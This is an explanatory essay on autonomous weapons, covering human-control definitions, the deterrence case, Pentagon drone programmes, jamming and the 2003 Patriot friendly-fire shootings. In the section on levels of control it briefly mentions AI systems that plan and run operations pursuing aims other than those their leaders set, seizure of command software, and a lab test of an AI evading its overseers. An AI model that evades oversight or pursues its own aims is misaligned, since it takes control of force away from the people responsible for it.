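# Autonomous weapons, deterrence and the risk of losing human control over military force

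## What autonomous weapons are and what human control means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Warships have carried defensive guns that work this way for decades. The current dispute is about how far to extend this autonomy to drones, missiles and the software that helps to direct armies. Many governments and companies argue that they must field such weapons, and advanced military AI generally, to deter rivals who are building them. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reports that some American defence leaders think the country may have to develop them if its competitors do, and that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. Another claim is that this technology could cause humans to lose control over decisions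 about force. Both claims can be true, and people who accept both still disagree about arms control. They can conclude that states should limit the weapons together, or that no state can safely hold back alone.

### The American definition

Most discussions start from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The first version, from November 2012, used the phrase "a human operator" in its definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time. The 2023 definition omits "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

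In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether a revised text has taken effect, so the definitions below date from January 2023.

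The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, but it may not choose which targets to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile sent against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile running the same software is autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of that model it comes across.

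That line can be unclear in practice. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the directive does not settle whether a person has selected those targets. The scenario is realistic, because tank crews that expect an air attack have every reason to scatter.

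The directive sets up a review procedure, though people often take it for a ban on machines that kill without human approval. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects rather than people. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Tan reads the directive as showing that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That seems too strong, because the text shows only that such a weapon would need senior officials' approval,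 and Tan concedes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it deploys none.

The directive also leaves out mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not itself a weapon system. This last exclusion is usually read as covering decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions for a person to formally approve. A draft 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would narrow the gap by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

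### Why states define the term differently

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the American test concerns the human's role in targeting, not the machine's technology. A simple device can therefore count as autonomous even if a more sophisticated one does not. Other governments have based their definitions on the machine's sophistication. The British Ministry of Defence has described an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, and has called less capable systems automated. France has reserved the term for weapons able to change their own rules of operation, above all by attacking targets outside a framework that people have set. Few if any weapons in service do that. At the other extreme, some definitions are broad enough to include land mines, which also attack without human approval.

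Some of the disagreement over definitions is sincere, because autonomy comes in degrees and any dividing line will look arbitrary. But governments also have interests at stake, since the definition determines what a treaty would forbid. A navy that relies on automatic missile defences has a reason to prefer wording that excludes them, and a government gives up little by supporting a ban on weapons so advanced that nobody has them. In September 2026 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on the subject did agree to characterise autonomous weapons, much as the United States does, as weapons and components that together identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that takes its decisions by consensus.

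### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand for human control is the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The crew of a remotely piloted drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video, pick the target and release the missile. A person is in the loop because no attack happens until someone approves it.

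By contrast, the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A sailor supervises it "on the loop", which means the sailor can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. The gun works this way because a missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon with a person on the loop, such as the Phalanx, is still an autonomous weapon, of a kind the directive calls operator-supervised.

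Loitering munitions are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area before diving into a target. In many models, a soldier watches through the camera and chooses the target, which puts a person in the loop. The Israeli Harpy instead searches for enemy radar signals and attacks a radar whose signal matches its programming. Nobody approves the target or supervises the final dive, so the person is out of the loop, as was reportedly also the case with some drones in Ukraine. A person still decides to launch the Harpy into a certain area and against a certain kind of radar, and diplomats disagree about whether that decision amounts to human control.

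### Three phrases for human control

The loop terms describe a person's position in the decision process but not how much that person knows or can do. An operator who approves a target in a few seconds, without knowing why the software proposed it, is still in the loop. Governments have therefore looked for wording that addresses the quality of human involvement.

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding phrase. Forty-two states backed it in a joint statement to the UN expert group in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education. It has no agreed definition either, but its supporters usually say the operator must know enough about the weapon and the surroundings to foresee what it will do, and must be able to make the judgements that the law of war requires and limit the weapon's tasks and types of target.

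The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision of the directive kept this wording, which had been central to the American position at the UN. Judgment is a lighter requirement than control, because on the American view a person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without steering it afterwards. A US government paper of 2018 explained that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon or setting. The directive refers to "commanders and operators", so the judgment may be that of an officer who planned the mission hours before.

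Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not making the phrase clearer. Tan uses a 2016 statement by the US mission to the UN to show that the vagueness is intentional. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but the clauses around it do set some requirements. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions off. Operators must use it with appropriate care and within the law of war.

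Drafts in the CCW talks combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this wording, the operator must be able to form a judgement and act on it, and how much judgement and control is enough depends on the setting. British policy similarly refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Negotiators have long disputed the CCW wording. The expert group's report of September 2026 calls for both control and human judgment, and allows people to exercise control indirectly, through measures they take before the weapon is used.

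Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours to destroy any air-defence radar it finds, and cannot recall it. Under the American phrase, this can be acceptable if the commander knows the weapon, has checked the area and has good reason to think that any radars there are military. Under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", it might be acceptable over open sea but not over a port, where conditions change within two hours. Many who insist on meaningful human control would object that the weapon cannot be recalled, although some would accept tight limits on area and time instead. The phrases overlap a good deal, but they differ most over whether a sound decision before launch can replace the ability to intervene afterwards.

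### Three levels at which people can lose control

All this wording concerns individual attacks. A government could keep a person in control of every attack and still end up in a war it did not want. It could also lose control of one missile without losing control of its army.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, and needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles. The goals of the subordinate parts must also fit those of the whole. Control in this sense has degrees and levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. It is also relative to a particular person or group, since one may keep control while another loses it.

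For military force, three levels matter:

- **A single strike.** A commander means to hit a military radar, and the munition dives on a civilian ship whose radar resembles it. The strike has escaped the commander's control, but the commander can still ground the remaining munitions and the government can still apologise.
- **Escalation between states.** The autonomous patrol boats of two rival navies meet, one fires a warning shot, the other is programmed to answer fire, and within minutes both sides have lost ships. Every shot followed instructions that some officer had approved. Neither government decided to start a battle.
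- **Command of the armed forces as a whole.** Political and military leaders find that they can no longer direct or halt their own forces. AI systems that plan and run operations might pursue aims other than those the leaders set, which is known as misalignment. Or a faction might seize the command software and give the orders itself, in which case some humans are in control and the responsible ones are not.

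The patrol boat example also shows that control of every part does not guarantee control of the whole. A rule that a human must approve each strike is therefore at best a partial safeguard against escalation, even if everybody obeys it.

Evidence about one level is also weak evidence about another. We can learn something about strikes from a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, but almost nothing about whether an army might one day stop obeying its government. A laboratory test in which an AI model evades its overseers is relevant to command of the forces, but has little to do with the reliability of a ship's gun. People use "loss of control" for all of these, and much of the public argument consists of answering a claim about one level with facts about another.

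### Deterrence, crisis stability and arms control

Deterrence is preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or would bring too much harm in return. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that it would fail. An island could do this with mines and anti-ship missiles in its coastal waters, or with a swarm of autonomous drones, so that an invasion fleet has little hope of landing. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the attack succeeds. The threat could come from a submarine hidden at sea that can destroy the attacker's cities, or from a system set to retaliate automatically.

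Either kind needs credibility, meaning the rival believes the defender can and will do what it threatens. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet assault during the Cold War, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out. Because credibility depends on what the rival believes, a secret weapon deters nobody, and one the rival thinks unreliable may deter very little.

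Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or escalating quickly. Two air forces that park their bombers in the open, where each can destroy the other's on the ground, have very little crisis stability, because the side that waits may lose all its bombers. Deterrence and crisis stability often go together, but not always. A fast and powerful weapon that is easy to destroy may discourage an attack in quiet times but, in a crisis, tempt both its owner and its owner's rival to shoot first.

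Arms control means limits that states agree to place on developing, holding or using weapons, through either a binding treaty or a political promise. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. The inspections provided verification, a way for each party to tell whether the other was keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks may depend only on its software, which its owner can change after an inspection.

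## The argument that deterrence requires autonomous weapons

A government that cannot inspect a rival's software has to guess whether the rival's drones wait for a person's approval before they attack. Many defence officials expect that before long they won't. From that expectation they reach the conclusion that deterrence requires autonomous weapons, in roughly these steps:

1. Rivals will field autonomous weapons, whatever other states do.
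2. Autonomy makes a force faster, lets it grow larger and protects it against jamming.
3. A side that keeps a person in every decision to attack will therefore lose to a side that does not.
4. A rival that expects to win is more likely to attack.
5. To prevent an attack, a state must therefore field autonomous weapons itself.

Officials rarely state all five steps of the argument together. American officials have made parts of it in public since at least 2016, and companies such as Palantir, which sells targeting software to the Pentagon, now make a similar argument.

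### Rivals who delegate more

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, promised that "we will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", The Cipher Brief reported. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he warned that the United States might face "a competitor that is more willing to delegate", and left open what it would then do. According to the Daily Herald, Work thought autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they would concentrate the power to act among a few leaders.

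That is a guess about motives, and the opposite guess is about as plausible, because a ruler who fears a coup may not want weapons that fire without orders.

In a January 2016 talk, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, called the problem the "Terminator Conundrum" (Garamone, *Vice Chairman*, Pentagon). He asked, "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?" (*The Terminator Conundrum*, Breaking Defense). That August he said that governments should examine laws and conventions that might stop anyone from building such weapons, but he expected that "there will be violators" (*‘Terminator conundrum’*, Washington Examiner). He also said that people would always be involved when the United States fights (*US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions*, 2016).

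So neither man concluded that the United States should take people out of the decision. The Congressional Research Service came closer in 2018, when it wrote that the US military might feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if enemy systems made it impractical to keep a person in the loop (quoted in Klare, 2019, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*).

The argument depends on the premise that rivals will give up human approval first. They will almost certainly field more autonomous weapons, but whether they will give up human approval is much less clear. Klare listed Russian robotic tanks and a range of Chinese uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, all with some autonomy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, report that China and Russia have named 2028 to 2030 as the period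 when large-scale automation of their forces should begin. They also complain that governments and manufacturers are vague about how autonomous their weapons are and whether anyone has used them in combat without oversight. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, since, as Klare noted, each power says it must build these weapons because the others are.

### Replicator and the defence of Taiwan

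The Pentagon turned the argument into a procurement programme in August 2023, when it announced Replicator. The plan was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon calls such systems "attritable", meaning that a commander can accept losing them.

Planners were thinking mainly of Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took command of US forces in the Indo-Pacific in 2024, told the Washington Post that June that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Drones in the air, on the water and beneath it would attack a Chinese invasion fleet as it crossed, giving other American forces about a month to arrive. Taiwan has also been buying drones, and in 2025 its defence ministry announced plans for nearly 50,000 over two years.

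This is deterrence by denial. To reach Taiwan, an invasion fleet must cross at least 130 kilometres of open water in ships that are slow and hard to replace, while the drones are cheap and numerous. But most of the small attack drones that have dominated the fighting in Ukraine can fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so they would be useful only if they were already on the island or on ships nearby.

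The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that the Replicator programme struggled to meet its fielding targets and that a series of test failures became public in September 2025. The Pentagon moved the programme to Special Operations Command late that year and folded it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

The group's budget request then grew enormously. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). All but $1 billion of that depended on reconciliation, a procedure by which the Senate can pass a spending bill with a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, divides the $53.6 billion of reconciliation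 money as follows:

| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles | 16.9 |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous operations under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Operators, training and upkeep | 4.3 |

Congress will probably provide far less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the group. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for core defence needs with one-time money. After the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, McDougall judged a reconciliation bill "likely off the table" (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). Later that month,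 Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already suggested in June that the department might give up some costly weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026).

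The planned quantities are still very large. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke in October of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years. At roughly $2,900 each, many will probably be simple machines that a soldier flies by video. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

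These sums are good evidence that the Pentagon believes in massed drones, but they reveal little about how far it means to remove people from decisions to attack. Software that lets machines work together accounts for about 8 per cent of the reconciliation request, and even that software does not have to select targets.

### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

The small attack drones that both armies fly in Ukraine send video to their pilots and receive commands by radio. A jammer overwhelms both signals with noise. The video tends to break up in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it, because the drone is flying low and is close to the target's own jammer. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so that the drone can no longer determine its position.

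Engineers have several ways to deal with jamming, which differ in how much control they give the machine. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps full control as far as the cable reaches. A drone that has lost satellite navigation can still fly where its operator sent it by comparing the ground below with stored images. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it after the link fails. A drone can also fly into the jammed area and look for a target itself.

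Only the last of these removes human approval. With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, and the American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. Terminal guidance can still be effective. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who singled out the Russian Lancet as particularly hard to defend against. The Lancet is a loitering munition that tracks its target with an onboard AI processor.

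Klare also described how drones could be ordered to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact with their controllers. With this backup in place, an enemy could use a jammer to decide when human approval ends.

The jamming argument is strongest where drones are beyond the reach of cables and far from any pilot. Over the Taiwan Strait, China would presumably try to jam radio and satellite links throughout the battle area, and an American drone launched from hundreds of kilometres away might have lost contact by the time it arrived. Chinese planners would know that drones unable to operate without a link would be useless there.

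### Why a smaller state may see it as a matter of survival

For a state with a much larger enemy, manpower matters as much as jamming. Taiwan has about 23 million people and China about 1.4 billion. Ukraine has fought since 2022 against a country with several times its population. Such a state loses a war in which each side loses soldiers at the same rate. If every drone needs a trained pilot, the supply of pilots also limits how many drones the state can use at once. Software that lets one operator direct twenty drones eases that limit.

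The stakes also change how such a state weighs the risk of error. For a distant power, a drone that hits the wrong ship is a scandal and perhaps a reason to end the programme. A government that expects to disappear if it loses may accept many such errors, especially on a front line that civilians have fled. But the defender is usually fighting on its own territory and among its own citizens, which gives it a strong reason to use weapons that can distinguish civilians from combatants. Civilians would also be present in the Taiwan Strait. China has used civilian ferries in landing exercises, and software that learned to sink ferries carrying troops could sink one carrying passengers.

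A person who rejects the deterrence argument for the United States could still accept it for Ukraine or Taiwan.

### Does the side that keeps people in the decision lose?

In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025) call humans a possible "chokepoint" that keeps a force from reaching decisive speed, and expect no military to forgo AI. The chokepoint argument is clearly right for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile, and navies accepted it decades ago.

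The argument is weaker for most attacks. If a drone flies for 20 minutes to reach its target, a person who takes 15 seconds to approve the attack adds very little delay. The main difficulties with requiring approval are the need for a radio link to carry it and the number of people needed to give it. Both are serious, but a force can reduce them with the methods above, or by letting one person approve an attack on a whole group of targets. Under the American directive, a commander who selects a particular invasion fleet has selected a "specific target group", and drones that divide its ships among themselves would still be semi-autonomous.

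The machines also have to work. Boyd and colleagues explain that current AI gives probable answers, which get worse as conditions depart from the examples the system learned from, and in war they constantly do. They say that this unreliability is why humans still piloted Ukraine's drones in late 2025. Some drones reportedly attacked there without a person's approval, so the claim is too sweeping, but it fits most of the fighting. AI has improved quickly since then, so unreliability is a poor reason to expect that requiring human approval will always be an advantage. For now, a side that stops requiring it early may waste its drones on decoys.

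### Can software deter?

Even if autonomous weapons would win a war, they deter a rival only if the rival believes this beforehand. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders apparently expected a quick victory. Ukraine's capacity to resist did not deter them because they underestimated it.

Software makes this problem worse. A government can parade ten thousand drones, and satellites can photograph the factory that builds them, but neither shows whether the drones can find a ship through jamming and smoke. A convincing demonstration would also help the rival work out how to defeat the system, perhaps with a new decoy or different paint. So the owner has a reason to hide the capability that is supposed to deter the rival. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The details are classified, and the public budget document says only that it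 will "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that rivals can see how many weapons a country has. Rivals can also learn something about how well the weapons work from exercises, and much more from their use in a real war. Uncertainty can deter too, because an admiral who cannot rule out that a drone swarm works must plan as if it might. This is probably enough for a mass of drones near Taiwan to deter. The case for removing human approval is weaker, because rivals cannot see that change from outside and so have little reason to be deterred by it. A rival may instead assume the change has been made and remove human approval from its own weapons.

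### Striking first

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons could make a crisis more dangerous even if each side bought them to deter the other. They imagine two hostile swarms at close range. Whichever attacks first could destroy much of the other, so each side has to program its swarm to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. The software might then mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and start the fighting. Nobody has yet seen two such swarms confront each other, so the argument remains theoretical, though a RAND wargame gave it some support.

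Klare made a similar argument about nuclear forces. Russia and China rely on submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If they believed that swarms of American drones could hunt these down, they might feel pressure to launch their missiles as soon as they detected a swarm. A government with that fear also has a motive to automate its retaliation.

Proponents reply that massed drones can make striking first less attractive. A surprise attack on an airfield or an aircraft carrier can cripple a force in an hour, while thousands of cheap drones spread over an island offer no such target. Klare himself reported the US Navy's reasoning that losing even a dozen robot ships would matter less than losing one large warship.

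Each side of this dispute is right about some autonomous weapons. Short-range drones dispersed along Taiwan's coast threaten little besides an invasion fleet, so China gains little by rushing to destroy them. Long-range swarms give one side or both a reason to attack early if they can reach missile launchers deep inside China, or if they are stored in a few warehouses within reach of Chinese missiles. Those who argue that a state invites attack when it is expected to lose seldom mention that a state may also attack because its rival is about to field a better force.

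### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to the argument on different grounds. Leaders who start a war face political opposition when their soldiers die, and replacing soldiers with machines reduces that opposition. A strong state could then invade or intervene against a weak one with little protest at home, while the weak state, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism instead. Between equals, small clashes would become easier to start, and some would grow. They make an assumption favorable to the weapons, that they would kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. By their reasoning, better technology makes the problem worse, because more capable machines replace more soldiers. They propose requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield.

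Defenders of the argument can answer that risking fewer lives also helps the side that wants to prevent a war. A promise to defend an ally is easier to believe if keeping it will not mean losing thousands of lives. The loss of a machine may also be easier to forgive. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate. He might well have gone ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew.

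Yet the United States might not have flown a crewed aircraft there at all, and the incident would then not have occurred. Drones also cannot make a promise of defence credible as the garrison in West Berlin did, because attacking them puts no soldiers' lives at risk. There is little evidence on either side, since hardly any state has yet fought with a largely autonomous force. The mechanism is plausible enough to count against the claim that such forces simply prevent war. However, it applies equally to drones that a pilot flies remotely, so it is more an objection to fighting without soldiers than to fighting without human approval.

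### Autonomy in general and the removal of human approval

The premises support a good deal of autonomy. A state that faces heavy jamming and a larger enemy has strong reasons to want drones that can navigate without satellites, coordinate with each other and keep tracking a target that a person has chosen. Without any of these capabilities, it may well look easy to defeat. The state can still require human approval when it uses such drones.

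To justify that step, the argument needs the further premise that no workable form of human approval is fast or robust enough in the situation at hand. This is true of missile defence. It may also be true of long-range drones over a jammed Taiwan Strait, at least after an invasion has begun, though a commander could still confine them to one stretch of sea, a few hours and certain classes of ship. The premise is much harder to defend for the patrols and standoffs before a war, when deterrence is supposed to work. There is usually time to ask a person, and a mistaken attack could start the war that the weapons were meant to prevent.

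## How the speed of machine combat limits human control

Every attack goes through the same few steps, and a person can control it only if those steps leave enough time. A sensor detects an object, and a crew or its software classifies it as a missile, an airliner or a flock of birds. A person or a machine then decides whether to attack. If the weapon fires, the rival responds, the sensor detects that response, and the steps repeat.

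*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, engages a target. The radar detects and classifies the object, and the crew adds information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The mode therefore determines whether the system fires when the operator does nothing, whether out of doubt, confusion or lack of time.

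### How many targets a person can check

An anti-ship missile flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 25 kilometres in about 37 seconds. If a ship's radar detects the missile at that distance, an operator who needs 10 seconds to check each target can check three before it arrives. If five apparent missiles approach together, the operator must approve them as a batch or leave them to the machine. An operator who approves the batch is judging that an attack is under way without checking each object, and could approve shooting down a helicopter returning to the ship.

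The crew has less than 37 seconds to act, because the ship has to destroy the missile well before it arrives. Suppose the crew wants to hit it at least 5 kilometres out, with interceptors that average 1,000 metres a second. The missile passes the 5-kilometre mark after 29 seconds and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach that point, so it must launch by the 24th second. If the radar takes 4 seconds to establish a track, about 20 seconds remain, which is enough to check two targets.

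The result depends heavily on the speed of the incoming weapon. With the same 25 kilometres and 10 seconds per target, and again ignoring the interceptor's flight, the numbers are roughly these:

| Incoming weapon | Speed, metres a second | Seconds until arrival | Targets one person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 250 | 100 | 10 |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 680 | 37 | 3 |
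| Missile at five times the speed of sound | 1,700 | 15 | 1 |

A navy can give the operator more time by using an aircraft with radar to detect missiles beyond the horizon. If the aircraft detects the supersonic missile at 75 kilometres, the operator has 110 seconds instead of 37. A navy can also assign more operators to the task. But the attacker can respond by adding missiles, using faster ones or launching from closer in, while the 10 seconds that a person needs will hardly shrink.

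### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the jet had not responded to the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and had followed the rules for self-defence.

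Many of the problems began before that minute. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying nearby. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

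After this, commanders tried to get a second look at each target before a battery could fire. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April (date from FlightGlobal, 2004), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. The officer had either forgotten what the order would do or never known. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unwarranted.

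The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the board found that crews operated the system in a "largely automatic" way, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It recommended giving operators more control.

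The board's figures also show that a very low error rate was still too high, because real targets were so rare. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but these two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds, six times the figure assumed above, so lack of time cannot fully explain the crew's deaths. Hawley traces both shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Ding (2024) puts more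 of the blame on a disconnect between the Army and its software contractors, and finds similar causes behind the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two accounts are compatible, and speed matters in both, because the Army had built its software and training for attacks that leave operators no time to question the machine, then used them in situations where operators had some time to do so.

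Supervision is also tedious. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

Human pilots make such mistakes too. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reported the military's preliminary finding that another US aircraft brought down an American F-16 that December through "incorrect targeting". The Patriot cases therefore do not show that automation causes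 more friendly fire than people do. They are much better evidence that a human supervisor can fail to catch a machine's error.

Restoring human control also weakened missile defence. After the second shooting, the Air Force had to specifically authorise every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The Iraqis happened to fire no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

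### How two systems can escalate together

In a third Patriot incident in 2003, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy one, fired at the radar. The radar was working as intended, and the pilot's response was appropriate given that belief. If software had controlled both the battery and the aircraft, each response could have triggered further fire from the other side.

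Suppose two rival navies, each hoping to deter the other, program their patrol boats to answer any attack with one and a half times the force. One accidental shot then draws replies of 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times its force, rising to 58 times by the tenth reply. If each reply takes two seconds, the tenth comes 20 seconds after the first shot. If an officer must approve each reply, and takes ten minutes to do so, the same sequence lasts an hour and 40 minutes, and someone will probably have telephoned the other side before it ends.

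An exchange like this escalates whenever the product of the two sides' multipliers is greater than one. A navy that programs its vessels to respond with only 0.8 times the force used against them will still be drawn into an escalating fight if its rival's multiplier is 1.5, because the product is 1.2. Its engineers cannot discover this by testing their own software, because the outcome also depends on the rival's software, which they cannot test. Faulty sensors can make the escalation worse, because a rule meant to match the enemy's force will exceed it if the sensors count two incoming shots as three.

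Real forces do not follow a single multiplier, and they run out of ammunition, but they could still be drawn into such an exchange. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has also worked at the Pentagon, warned of this kind of "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described it as a series of interactions so fast that people struggle to control the escalation.

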